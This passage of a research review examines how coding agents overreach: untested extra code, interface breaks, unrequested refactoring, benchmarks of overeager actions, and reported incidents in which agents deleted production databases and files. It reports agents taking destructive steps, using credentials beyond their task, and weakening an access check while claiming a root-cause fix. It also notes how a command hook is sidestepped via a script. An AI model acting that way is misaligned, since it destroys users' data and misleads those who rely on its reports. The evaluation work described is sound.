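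They could check 3,559 of the unneeded code units this way. Undoing the unit changed the program's behaviour in 89% of these cases, for example because the unit had raised or suppressed an error on inputs close to those in the tests.

| Effect of undoing an "unneeded" unit | Share |
|---|---|
| Behaviour changes; the developers' version matches the agent's full patch | 35.5% |
| Behaviour changes; the developers' version matches the patch without the unit | 44.6% |
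| Behaviour changes; mixed results or no match | 8.5% |
| No change in any script | 11.5% |

The first row is code that does something the developers' patch also does but the tests don't check. The second row contains the clearest unrequested changes, where the agent altered behaviour that the developers left alone. These units are roughly one in ten of the code units the agents wrote.

The comparison with developers depends on how this untested code counts:

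| A unit counts as needed if undoing it... | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| makes the task's tests fail | 0.887 | 0.864 |
| makes the tests fail, or removes behaviour that the developers' patch shares | 0.925 | 0.970 |
| makes the tests fail, or changes behaviour at all | 0.978 | 0.970 |

Under the stricter standard in the second row, the agents go from leading the developers by 2.3 percentage points to trailing them by 4.5. Twelve models fall significantly below the developers, and none stays above them. But that standard favours developers by design, because any behaviour that a developer's unit adds automatically matches the developers' patch, while an agent's reasonable alternative may not. The third row has the opposite fault, because it counts every unrequested change in behaviour as needed.

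The data support the conclusion that agents' tests and documentation explain most of the difference in patch size between agents and developers on SWE-bench Verified, and that most of the code in agents' patches is needed. They do not show that agents write less unneeded code than developers. Nobody has yet asked human reviewers whether they would remove the units that the method marks as unneeded.

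Comparing scores across benchmarks also requires a developer baseline. On SWE-bench Pro, where developer patches are larger, the developers scored about 0.5 and the two models tested scored about 0.6. The developers' score is probably low because the tests cover less of their work, not because half of it was unneeded.

### Why small repairs can look worse

Zhu and colleagues found heavy over-editing in single functions, while Goel and colleagues found that most code in repository patches was needed. Both can be right, because necessity precision is measured on whole blocks. If an agent submitted GPT-5.4's 60-line rewrite for a one-line bug as a single block, undoing it would bring the bug back, so the patch would score a perfect 1. Nearly all of the same rewrite would count as excess edit distance.

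The tasks differ too. The function-level tests needed repairs of only one or two lines, so even a modest rewrite was large by comparison. Fixing a real bug often requires changes in several places, and a developer's fix is rarely the smallest possible one. However, large rewrites inside needed blocks can't be the norm on SWE-bench Verified, because the median model changed fewer lines of code than the developers did. They are more likely in patches from Gemini 3.7 Flash, which changed 1.36 times as many lines as the developers.

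Goel and colleagues also studied only patches that solved the task, so they left out cases where an extra edit caused the failure. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes one such case from Astropy, an astronomy library. The task was to add one argument to a function that writes text tables. A model working alone produced a 24-line patch that passed the hidden tests. In a second setup, a reviewer model and a critic model discussed the work, and the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called `read()` separately. The agent then added a `read()` method and removed an existing class variable, neither of which the task required, and the resulting 32-line patch failed.

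### Code that agents keep extending

A single patch shows little about what happens when an agent builds on its own work for weeks. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 36 programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint the agent received new requirements and had to extend the program it had already written. The instructions described only what the program should do, so the agent chose how to organise the code.

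Orlanski and colleagues track two kinds of decline. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. They calculate it from the number of separate paths through each function, which grows with every `if` or loop:

```
mass of a function = paths through it × √(its lines of code)
erosion   = mass of functions with more than 10 paths / mass of all functions
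verbosity = wasteful or duplicated lines / all lines
```

A function with 12 paths and 100 lines has a mass of 12 × √100, or 120. Ten helper functions with two paths and nine lines each have a mass of 2 × √9, or 6, apiece, for a total of 60. A program made of these 11 functions has an erosion of 120/180, or 0.67.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, the main function of a program by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints, because the model handled seven command-line options with nearly identical branches instead of writing a shared helper. Those branches would probably count as needed under necessity precision, since removing one would break the option it handles, even though the code is badly organised.

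Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' programs with 473 open-source Python projects. Average erosion was 0.68 for the agents and 0.34 for the projects, and average verbosity was 0.44 for the agents and 0.19 for the projects. The verbosity gap may be overstated, because the 137 patterns that define wasteful code are partly based on habits seen in agents. The erosion measure doesn't have this bias, but new command-line programs are not directly comparable to established libraries. Erosion also rose over time in 53% of the human projects, so decline is not unique to agents.

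Instructions to avoid wasteful code improved the quality of the initial code more than they slowed its later decline. With GPT-5.5, the instructions lowered average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints at which the program passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Quality still declined from the first checkpoint to the last for two of the three models given these instructions. GPT-5.4 was the exception.

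The 14.8% was the best result of any model, and no model completed a whole problem. Long sequences remain difficult for newer models. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine models 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps each. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed every step in 18.5% of its runs. They did not measure code quality, so their results cannot show whether untidy code caused the failures.

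### Does the extra code make later work harder?

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, gave agents the same tasks from two starting points, one with the developers' earlier changes and one with the agent's own. The agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own changes.

Most of that harm came from bugs rather than extra lines. In about two-thirds of cases, the agent's earlier code failed tests for earlier tasks. When it passed them all, agents did about as well building on it as on the developers' code. The number of excess lines in an earlier change did not predict failure on the next task. This is good evidence that extra lines alone do little harm to later agents, but it doesn't show how they affect the people who have to read the code.

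Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found that agent-written code was often harder for agents to build on, even when it passed its tests. They removed the bodies of functions from real projects, had agents rewrite them, and then gave an agent a follow-up task on either the rewritten code or the human original. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the agent solved fewer follow-up tasks on the agent-written code. The largest drop was 13.1 points. They used older models than Pan and colleagues, and their follow-up tasks were more closely tied to the rewritten functions, which may explain the different results.

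The size and complexity of the rewritten code did not explain the drop in this experiment either. Changes to input checks and error handling predicted it better. Where only one of the two versions led to success, such changes multiplied the odds that it was the human version by 1.83. Goel and colleagues found the same kind of change in code that the tests marked as unneeded. An extra check like the shop's check for negative prices adds only a few lines, but it can break a later feature, such as refunds, that needs the values it rejects.

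## How often do agents break interfaces that other code relies on?

Agents break interfaces less often than people do overall, but more often when the job is refactoring or routine maintenance. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) found changes that could break other code in 3.45% of agents' edits to Python files, compared with 7.40% of humans' edits. The study counted only changes to interface definitions. An edit can also change what the code does without changing those definitions, and such edits are harder to count and easier to miss in review.

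### Kinds of interface change

In the online shop, an agent could break other files in several ways:

| Change | Example | Effect on existing code |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Deleting `orderTotal` | Every call fails |
| Renaming | `orderTotal` becomes `getTotal` | Calls to the old name fail |
| New required parameter | `orderTotal(order, currency)` | Every call is one argument short |
| Reordered parameters | `fee(weight, distance)` becomes `fee(distance, weight)` | Calls still run, but give wrong fees |
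| Changed return type | The total comes back as the text `"90.00"` | Adding a delivery fee of 5 gives `"90.005"` |
| Loosened type | `items: Item[]` becomes `items: any` | The checker stops checking code that uses `items` |

TypeScript's checker reports the first three wherever the shop's own typed code uses the function. Another company that has installed the shop's code as a package will find out only after upgrading. Python doesn't require type checking, so a call to a deleted function may not fail until the program reaches that line. Type checkers in both languages don't detect swapped parameters of the same type.

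Whether a looser type is safe depends on which way data flows. A function that accepted only numbers can start accepting text without affecting its callers, but if it starts returning text as well, they may receive something they cannot handle. In the shop, some files fill `items` and others read it, so allowing new kinds of value could break the files that read it. If the looser type is precise, such as "a list or a lookup table", the checker reports each of those files that handles only lists, but if the type is `any`, it reports none of them.

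Suppose a developer later edits the file that imports orders from a partner site, and stores the items in a `Map`, JavaScript's lookup table. The type checker would have rejected this under the original interface, but now it accepts it. The patched `orderTotal` loops while its counter is below `order.items.length`, but a `Map` has a `size` and no `length`. The comparison is therefore false from the start, the loop never runs, and every discounted order from the partner totals zero. The import file and `total.ts` don't reference each other, so only the type `Item[]` in the shared interface kept them consistent, and the agent removed that type while fixing a discount.

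### Agents and humans compared

Ferdous and colleagues took their data from AIDev, a collection of GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can review and merge. The collection holds 932,791 pull requests from five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) and ends on 1 August 2025 (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026, *AIDev*).

Ferdous and colleagues kept 4,798 agent and 1,026 human pull requests from the Python projects in AIDev's subset of more popular projects. These covered new features, bug fixes, performance work, refactoring and chores (routine upkeep, such as updating dependencies). They split the pull requests into file patches, each containing the changes to one file from one commit (a saved step in a project's history). After dropping tests and examples, they had 23,333 agent and 36,991 human file patches.

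Their detector reconstructs the code as it was before and after each block of changed lines and parses both versions into syntax trees, which are outlines of the classes, functions and parameters. It then compares the trees using 17 patterns of removals, modifications and additions from AexPy, an earlier tool for finding breaking changes in Python packages. Two of the researchers reviewed 94 of the 3,538 detections, and one confirmed 90 and the other 88. The check found few false alarms but didn't measure how many breaks the detector missed.

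Counted by pull request instead of by file patch, 11.3% of the agents' and 21.2% of the humans' contained at least one potential break. Among the agents, the rate per file patch ran from 2.62% for OpenAI Codex to 5.10% for Claude Code. The type of task made a larger difference:

| Task | Agents' file patches with a potential break | Humans' |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
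| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores | 9.35% | 4.95% |

Ferdous and colleagues conclude that agents are safer than humans at generating code and riskier at maintaining it. Performance work is an exception, because they class it as generation but agents did worse than humans at it. The human figure for performance work is unreliable, though, because the sample is small. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) found only 88 human pull requests labelled as performance work in AIDev, across all programming languages.

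These percentages count requested and unrequested breaks alike, because the detector examines the diff but not the request. This matters most for refactoring, where a new interface may be the goal. The breaks are also only potential ones, because the detector doesn't check whether other code uses the changed function or whether the agent updated the callers in the same pull request. The bug-fix row is the most informative about unrequested edits, since fixing a bug seldom requires a new interface. In that row, the agents' rate was half the humans'.

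Even that gap may partly reflect the work people take on. The human pull requests averaged 36 file patches and the agents' about five. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared merged pull requests in AIDev across languages and found that the humans' also touched more files and deleted more lines. In a random pair of one human and one agent pull request, the chance that the human's touches more files is 45 percentage points higher than the chance that the agent's does. Counting by file patch corrects for the number of files but not for the kind of work, and reorganising half a library will change more interfaces than fixing a typo, however careful the programmer is.

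Peng and colleagues' description of AIDev raises three further problems for the comparison:

- AIDev's human pull requests come from projects with at least 500 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users), while 100 were enough for the agents' projects.
- Merge commits, which copy in changes made elsewhere, supplied two-thirds of the change records in an AIDev sample that Peng and colleagues had used in a pilot. They removed them. Ferdous and colleagues mention no such step, so some of the breaks they counted may be other people's work.
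- AIDev takes its task labels from the titles of pull requests or, failing that, from the model GPT-4.1-mini. In a hand-checked sample of 28 pull requests, these labels picked out only 53% of those about performance.

The last problem makes the breakdown by task less reliable than the overall rates. All the figures also cover only one language and agents from late 2024 to mid-2025. Peng and colleagues extended the data to June 2026 and used the same star threshold for both groups, but they studied performance changes, so their results don't provide newer counts of breaking changes.

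Ferdous and colleagues describe a "Confidence Trap", in which agents introduce breaks even when highly confident, but the data probably cannot support this claim. They found a potential break in 3.16% of file patches with a confidence score of 10 and 3.96% of those with a score of 9. The paper on the AIDev dataset mentions no confidence reported by agents. However, the dataset does contain task labels made by a GPT model, and the score most likely records that model's confidence in its label. If so, a 10 means that a pull request was plainly a bug fix, for example, and the score does not measure agents' confidence that their code is safe.

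### Refactoring mixed into other work

Agents can also change an interface by refactoring code during an unrelated task. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) searched 14,998 Java commits made with agents, about nine in ten of them with OpenAI Codex. The study used RefactoringMiner, a program that compares two versions of the code and recognises 103 kinds of refactoring, such as renaming a method or moving a class. The program found 51,412 refactorings, 36.6% of them in commits whose messages did not announce any. Ferdous and colleagues cite an older figure of over 53% from the same research.

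The true share of mixed-in refactoring may be higher than 36.6%. Horikawa and colleagues treated a commit as announcing refactoring if its message matched any of 87 patterns from earlier research, including words beginning with "fix" and "add". A commit that renames three methods under the message "Add login page" would count as announcing refactoring.

Among the announced refactorings, 52.4% changed only signatures, the declared parts of a class, method or field that other code can see. The figure for human refactoring in an earlier study was 54.9%, so agents do not seem to focus on interfaces more than people do when they refactor. If the same holds in Python, something else must explain the higher break rate in agents' refactoring, such as differences in the tasks people give them.

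*Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a cleaner test because none of its tasks was a request for refactoring. It used RefactoringMiner to detect refactoring in 3,691 patches written for 128 bug reports and feature requests from open-source Java projects. Three agent systems produced the patches using 12 models, all now old, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Refactoring appeared in 21.4% of the agents' patches and 36.7% of the developers' own. Every model's rate was below the developers', ranging from 11.5% for Doubao-1.5-pro to 28.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among the agent systems, the rate was 25.9% with SWE-agent, which also made the most refactorings per patch, and 14.7% with OpenHands.

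Averages don't show the worst cases. Tian and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to delete three lines of dead code and returned 16,881 lines of changes across 89 files. They also excluded two patches from their statistics because the agent had rolled a whole project back to an earlier version, changing 476 files in one patch and 111 in the other.

After adjustment for task difficulty, model, agent system and patch size, patches with mixed-in refactoring had 58% lower odds of compiling. Their odds of solving the task were about the same, perhaps because many of the patches that failed to compile would have failed the tests anyway. For refactorings of whole methods, both the odds of compiling and the odds of solving the task were more than 75% lower. Refactorings that removed something, such as an unused parameter, were associated with better results. These are correlations, and a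 model that has misunderstood a problem may be more likely both to restructure the code and to get it wrong.

One failed patch shows how a changed parameter does the damage. The task concerned jackson-databind, a Java library for reading JSON data, in which a class needed a way to update an existing object. The successful patches left the class's two-parameter `deserialize` method alone and added a three-parameter version beside it. Agentless, a system that follows a fixed series of repair steps, was running the model Qwen2.5-72B and changed the existing method instead:

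```diff
- deserialize(JsonParser jp, DeserializationContext ctxt)
+ deserialize(JsonParser jp, DeserializationContext ctxt, T intoValue)
```

The class inherits from a parent that requires the two-parameter method, so the code no longer compiled once that method was gone. The Java compiler detected the error immediately because it could check the class against its parent. In a library used by other projects, the same edit to an ordinary public method could compile cleanly and fail only when those projects upgrade.

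Tian and colleagues also built a repair tool, RefUntangle. It gives a language model the task, the patch and the list of refactorings, and prompts it to assess whether each refactoring is necessary and safe. The model then removes the unnecessary refactorings and repairs those that are necessary but unsafe. Among flagged patches that had not solved their task, the share that compiled rose from 19% to 47% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, and from 20% to 30% with DeepSeek V3.2. Only 16 of 370 and 6 of 476 of these patches, respectively, solved the task after repair. Part of the gain may come simply from having a second model revise the code. DeepSeek flagged 71% of the patches with refactoring and Gemini flagged 50%, so neither figure is a firm estimate of how often the refactoring was unneeded.

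### Changed behaviour behind the same interface

Refactoring is supposed to keep behaviour the same, but code can behave differently even when its interface still matches. In 2025 Sketch, a company that makes a coding agent, had an outage after a language model refactored some of its code. While moving a block of code from one file to another, the model changed a `break` to a `continue`, according to Schneier on Security's *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (2025). This turned an error-logging step into an infinite loop, which crashed the system.

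An invented loop from the shop shows why one word matters so much:

```ts
while (true) {
  const order = queue.next();
  if (order === undefined) {
    log("queue closed");
    break;               // after the move: continue
  }
  process(order);
}
```

With `break`, the program logs the message once and leaves the loop, but with `continue`, it returns to the top, where the queue is still closed, and logs the same message repeatedly until something fails. Both versions pass type checking, and any function around the loop keeps its name, parameters and return type, so tools that compare interfaces would not detect the change.

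A person reviewed the change at Sketch, but flyingpenguin's *Let AI Dangle* quotes the company's explanation that it was "a small enough change in a larger code movement" to go unnoticed. Git, the version-control system that produces most diffs, can detect when a whole file has been moved and edited, but not when a block has been moved within a file. The reviewer sees one long deletion and one long addition, and has to compare them word by word to find the difference. This makes a large unrequested move hard to review even when nearly every line is identical.

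Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, measured how often this kind of change happens. They asked six models to simplify or speed up small Python programs from three public benchmarks, and told them to return the code unchanged if they could not improve it safely. They then used differential fuzzing to run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 or 2,000 automatically generated inputs, and counted a refactoring as a failure if any output differed.

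Of the 3,538 refactorings that ran, 933 (26%) changed the program's behaviour. The rate ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral, and was about the same for requests to simplify the code as for requests to speed it up. The benchmarks' own tests passed 202 of the 933, so about 6% of all the refactorings changed behaviour without failing a test. Having more tests did not help much. The benchmark with 21 tests per program missed 22.4% of the behaviour changes, and the one with three missed 21.6%.

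The shop could have the same problem if it gave 5% off any order with no recorded discount, using `order.discount ?? 0.05`. The `??` operator uses 0.05 only when the discount is missing. If a model tidies this into `order.discount || 0.05`, customers with a discount of zero also get 5% off when they should pay full price. The shop's two tests still pass because they use discounted orders. A fuzzer would need only one order with a discount of zero to expose the difference.

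Current coding agents may do much better than these rates suggest. Dristi and Dwyer tested GPT-4o and five open models with 13 to 32 billion parameters, and each model answered once, without running any code. But the programs were small and self-contained, and the failure rate rose from 22% on the benchmark with the simplest functions to 32% on the one with complete programs. The finding about tests should hold for longer than the failure rates, because it depends on what the tests cover, not on which model wrote the code.

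### When the narrow edit is wrong

But some rules belong in shared code, and an agent that avoids editing it will put them in the wrong place. Suppose a customer complains about an invoice for 89.9999 and a user asks the agent to fix it. The agent rounds the number in `invoice.ts` with a one-line patch that changes no interface and passes every test. But the checkout page also calls `orderTotal` and still uses the unrounded number, so the amount a customer pays can now differ from the invoice by a cent. Rounding inside `orderTotal` would have fixed both, but it would have meant changing a function that many files share.

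The broader edit could just as easily be the mistake. If the shop's accounts need unrounded totals to calculate tax, changing `orderTotal` would corrupt the accounts. Existing tests can show which edit is right only if they already check the rule. The agent has to find the answer in the project, such as in a policy document or in how other files treat money, or ask the user.

Agents seem to favor local fixes. In Every's *when your vibe coded app goes viral and then goes down*, a developer who launched an app built with Codex complains that coding models often repair the immediate problem without looking for its root cause, and that the code risks becoming a patchwork of quick fixes. That is one person's experience, but data from Tian and colleagues are consistent with it. In 25.5% of the agents' patches, the developer's fix for the same problem included refactoring and the agent's did not,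 while the reverse was true in only 10.6%. Some of the developers' refactoring was surely optional tidying. But where it moved a rule into shared code, the agent's smaller patch may have left the same bug everywhere else the rule was needed.

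## Do agents change or delete things outside the code they were asked to edit?

Agents sometimes change or delete things outside the code they were asked to edit, but nobody has a reliable figure for how often this happens in ordinary use. In two benchmarks designed to provoke this behaviour, agents did it in 0.2% to 57% of runs, depending on the agent, model and scoring rules.

An unrequested edit to source code appears in the diff, and a developer can usually restore the earlier version from Git. An agent that runs commands can also change or delete things that Git doesn't hold. In the online shop, these might include:

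| What the agent damages | Does the diff show it? | How to recover it |
|---|---|---|
| `total.ts`, as last committed | Yes | Restore it from Git |
| A colleague's uncommitted edits to `total.ts` | No, if the agent resets the file | Editor history or a backup |
| `.env`, which holds the payment keys | No | A separate copy |
| The customer database | No | A database backup |
| `.git`, which holds the project's history | No | A copy of the repository elsewhere |

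Developers deliberately keep files like `.env` out of Git, because anyone who can read the code could otherwise read the keys.

### Harmless tasks with a temptation

Qu and colleagues built OverEager-Gen, which generates test tasks for coding agents. An agent can finish each task without overstepping, but the folder contains something that might lead it to do more. They started with 101 tasks and made 500 variants, changing features such as the wording, the number of distracting files and how explicit the request's limits were. They ran the variants on Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, pairing these agents with six models in 15 combinations, for a total of about 7,500 runs.

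Each agent worked in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. Software recorded the agent's shell commands and built-in file operations, and compared the folder before and after the run. It then applied fixed rules to detect particular overeager actions, such as deleting `.env.old`, the password file from the earlier clean-up example. Three of the four products deleted it. Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted everything in the folder, including the project's readme.

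Other tasks could be completed by weakening security. In one, the user asked for help with a test that was failing with the error "unauthorized". Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the access check to let everyone through and left a comment where the real check should have been. In its summary, it described this as fixing the root cause. In another task, the user asked to deploy a service to a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 searched the user's command history for a database password, copied it into a configuration file and completed the deployment. A benchmark that checked only whether the deployment worked would have counted that run as a success.

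The rules raise some false alarms. Qu and colleagues had two people review 50 runs, including 25 that the rules had flagged. The reviewers confirmed 19 of the 25 and found no overeager runs that the rules had missed. However, they could see the rules' verdicts while judging, so this was not an independent check.

### Stating the limits in the prompt

A benchmark has to define what the agent may touch, and the simplest way is to say so in the prompt. Qu and colleagues found that this can hide the behaviour they wanted to measure. They wrote two versions of 76 tasks, identical except that one included a "Scope of consent" section, and gave both to Claude Code:

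| Model in Claude Code | Overeager runs, limits stated | Overeager runs, limits removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

When the section is included, an agent only has to follow the stated limits. Otherwise, it has to work out from the request and the files what the user would allow, as it usually must in real work.

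The effect was much smaller in the main set of 500 tasks. With GLM-4.6, Claude Code was overeager in 14.4% of tasks that didn't mention limits and 11.8% of tasks that stated them, a difference that could be due to chance. Qu and colleagues chose the smaller set of 76 tasks by hand, and they treat the larger effect as an upper bound. Results from that set were also unstable. The MiniMax rate without stated limits fell from 21.1% to 6.6% when they repeated the test with a different random seed.

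Stating the limits is therefore worthwhile, but an agent may still violate them. In one task with explicit limits, OpenHands running GLM-4.6 deleted a folder called `legacy`, which contained a readme marked "do not delete" and a database file that the company had to keep for compliance.

### Harness and model

The choice of harness changed the results more than the choice of model did. These are the shares of overeager runs for the three models that Qu and colleagues tested in every harness:

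| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The 27.7% figure is doubtful. The paper reports 500 runs for it, but no whole number of runs out of 500 gives that percentage. The severity score for the combination is also too low for so many overeager runs, since each should add at least one point. Without that figure, the rates were still higher in the other three harnesses (5.4% to 13.5%) than in OpenHands (0.2% to 4.5%). OpenHands completed about 75% of its tasks, slightly more than the others, so doing less work doesn't explain its lower rates.

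Qu and colleagues attribute the low rates to OpenHands asking the user before it continues. This is hard to confirm because they turned off confirmation prompts in OpenHands, Claude Code and Codex CLI, and gave Codex CLI full access to its container. The experiment therefore measures what agents do without needing approval, and can't show how many overeager actions a prompt would have prevented. The gap may come from other parts of the harness, such as its built-in instructions or when it hands control back to the user.

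Despite its low average, OpenHands did poorly on clean-up tasks. In a repeat of the benchmark using GLM-4.6, it was overeager in 10 of 25 such tasks, compared with 2 of 25 for Claude Code.

### A second benchmark reverses the ranking

*SNARE*, a follow-up by largely the same team, ran four harnesses with five models, 500 times per combination. It classed 19.5% of the 10,000 runs as overeager. The harness again mattered most, explaining 56% of the variation between combinations, while the model explained 21% and the particular pairing of the two explained the rest. But OpenHands went from the lowest rate to the highest, as the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show:

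| Harness, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qu and colleagues | *SNARE* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

Differences in scoring probably explain much of the reversal. Qu and colleagues flagged a run only if it triggered a rule written for that task. *SNARE* also flags any run that leaves a file added or deleted, even if the user would have accepted the change, so a forgotten scratch file can count as much as a deleted password file. The task-specific rules alone flagged about 2% to 6% of runs on average, so most of the 19.5% seems to come from the file rule. All 19 combinations that ran one task were flagged even though the task explicitly permitted the action it was testing for.

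*SNARE* also searches more actively for failures, by learning which kinds of task most often make a given agent overstep and running more of them. It adds pressure to the prompts with phrases such as "ASAP, demo in 5 minutes" or "Feel free to clean up anything else", though many users would mean the second phrase as permission. According to the paper, its rates measure how often the method can provoke overstepping, not how often agents overstep in normal use.

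The two benchmarks show that a model's behaviour in one harness is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. They don't show which harness is safest, and both tested models that newer ones have since replaced. One finding from *SNARE* depends less on the file rule. In a task to move an old database to a new format, all four harnesses copied the live database's login details into the migration script, so anyone who later received the script would also have received the password. A cautious agent would have referred to the environment variable that holds those details.

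### Three reported deletions

Real incidents show how much an agent can destroy, although the public accounts vary in quality.

According to an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm linked to AI, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a business's live production database in July 2025. It did so during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. *SNARE* cites the entry, which puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records. Qu and colleagues cite it too but call the job a deployment task, so the user's original request is less certain than the damage the entry records.

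In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, according to its founder, Jer Crane. He says the agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the code editor Cursor, was doing routine work in the staging environment when it found login details that did not match. According to Crane's account in the AI Incident Database, the agent decided on its own to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It used an unrelated access token (a digital key for a service) that it had found and that allowed any operation on Railway, including deletion. The volume held the production database and its recent backups, and Crane says one call to Railway deleted both in nine seconds.

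Railway's response supports the basic facts. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway restored the data and extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. Cursor and Anthropic had not made comparable statements at that point. The agent's reasons are much less certain. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane says that the agent, when asked to explain itself, listed the safety rules it had broken, but a model can write a plausible explanation afterwards that isn't the real cause. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* also warns that some of the details come from the chatbot.

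**Windows junctions, September 2026.** A developer asked Claude Code to update a mirror, which is a second copy of a project. As Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, reports, the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk. A simplified layout shows the danger:

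```text
mirror/                  old copy, meant for deletion
  notes/                 ordinary folder
  data/  ->  live/data/  junction
live/
  data/                  working files
```

A safe script would remove the link at `mirror/data` and leave `live/data` alone. The developer says the agent's script instead followed each junction as if it were an ordinary folder and deleted the files it pointed to. Its log listed 55,550 deletions in 103 seconds. Of these, 7,332 files belonged to the old mirror, and the developer counts the other 48,218 as live project files. The script also damaged the project's `.git` folder, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. The agent told the developer it had broken something only after the script had finished.

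The log figures add up and the mechanism is plausible, but Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the loss. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* traces the story to a now-deleted Reddit post. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* relies on TechRadar, so it adds little evidence.

If Crane's account is right, the PocketOS agent took a step outside its task. The Windows agent, by contrast, had a good reason to delete the old mirror, but a bug in its script caused it to delete live files too.

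### How far to trust user reports

Other users describe similar losses. In the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one user says they asked Codex to delete unnecessary files from a project folder and lost 700 GB from across the drive. *CRITICAL BUG* blames Google's Antigravity agent for wiping a drive while it had permission to run commands automatically. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a newer model deleting a user's home directory after mistaking it for a temporary backup.

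Such reports can be wrong about the cause, even when they look carefully investigated. In March 2026 a user reported that Claude Code was discarding uncommitted work every ten minutes. The evidence, which Bob (2026) called thorough in *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent*, included more than 95 log entries at exact ten-minute intervals and a live demonstration of a file reverting. The user later found that a tool they had built themselves and left running was discarding the work, according to an update quoted on Hacker News.

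### Permission prompts, sandboxes and backups

Permission prompts work only if they appear at the right moment and the user can recognise a dangerous step. Daniel Vaughan's blog on Codex CLI describes an approval setting called `on-request`, which lets the agent make edits and run commands inside the project folder but requires it to ask before acting outside it. As described, this setting would let an agent delete `.env.old` from the project folder without asking. A prompt might not have helped the Windows developer either, because a request to run a script that deletes the old mirror would have sounded reasonable. The mistake was in how the script handled junctions.

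A sandbox uses the operating system to limit what the agent's commands can reach, regardless of the model's output. According to Vaughan, Codex CLI's default sandbox allows writing only in listed folders and blocks network access. Blocking the network would have stopped the PocketOS agent from calling Railway, but many deployment tasks need a connection. A sandbox also can't protect everything in the project folder, because the agent has to write there. Claude Code has a sandbox too, but Antipov points out that on Windows it requires WSL2, a Linux environment that runs inside Windows.

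Vaughan also recommends hooks, which are small programs that inspect each command before it runs and can block it. One of his examples blocks any command containing `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything inside it. This would stop the most obvious deletions, but if an agent writes a deletion script and runs it with `python cleanup.py`, the hook lets it through because the command doesn't contain `rm -rf`. Codex CLI can also send risky actions to a second agent for review, and that agent might read the script before approving it.

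Other protections don't depend on anyone spotting the dangerous command. A token limited to the staging environment would have kept the PocketOS agent out of the production database. A delay before permanent deletion gives the owner time to undo it. Backups help only if the agent can't delete them too. PocketOS kept its recent backups on the volume the agent deleted, and the Windows developer's only up-to-date project history was in a folder the script could reach.

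## How often do models invent package names, and do attackers register them?

In an April 2026 test, five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named. By November, people had registered about 1% of the invented names, and at least one of those packages contained malware.

An agent can also do damage outside the code it is editing by installing a package. If the package doesn't exist, the install command fails and the developer loses a few minutes, but if an attacker has registered the name, it downloads the attacker's code, which can run during installation.

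### Where "one in five" comes from

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) found that about one in five packages recommended by 16 AI models from 2023 and 2024 did not exist. Writers on AI coding often cite this figure. The researchers gave the models coding questions in Python and JavaScript and collected 576,000 answers. About half of the questions came from Stack Overflow, and Llama 2, an open model, wrote the rest from the descriptions of popular packages.

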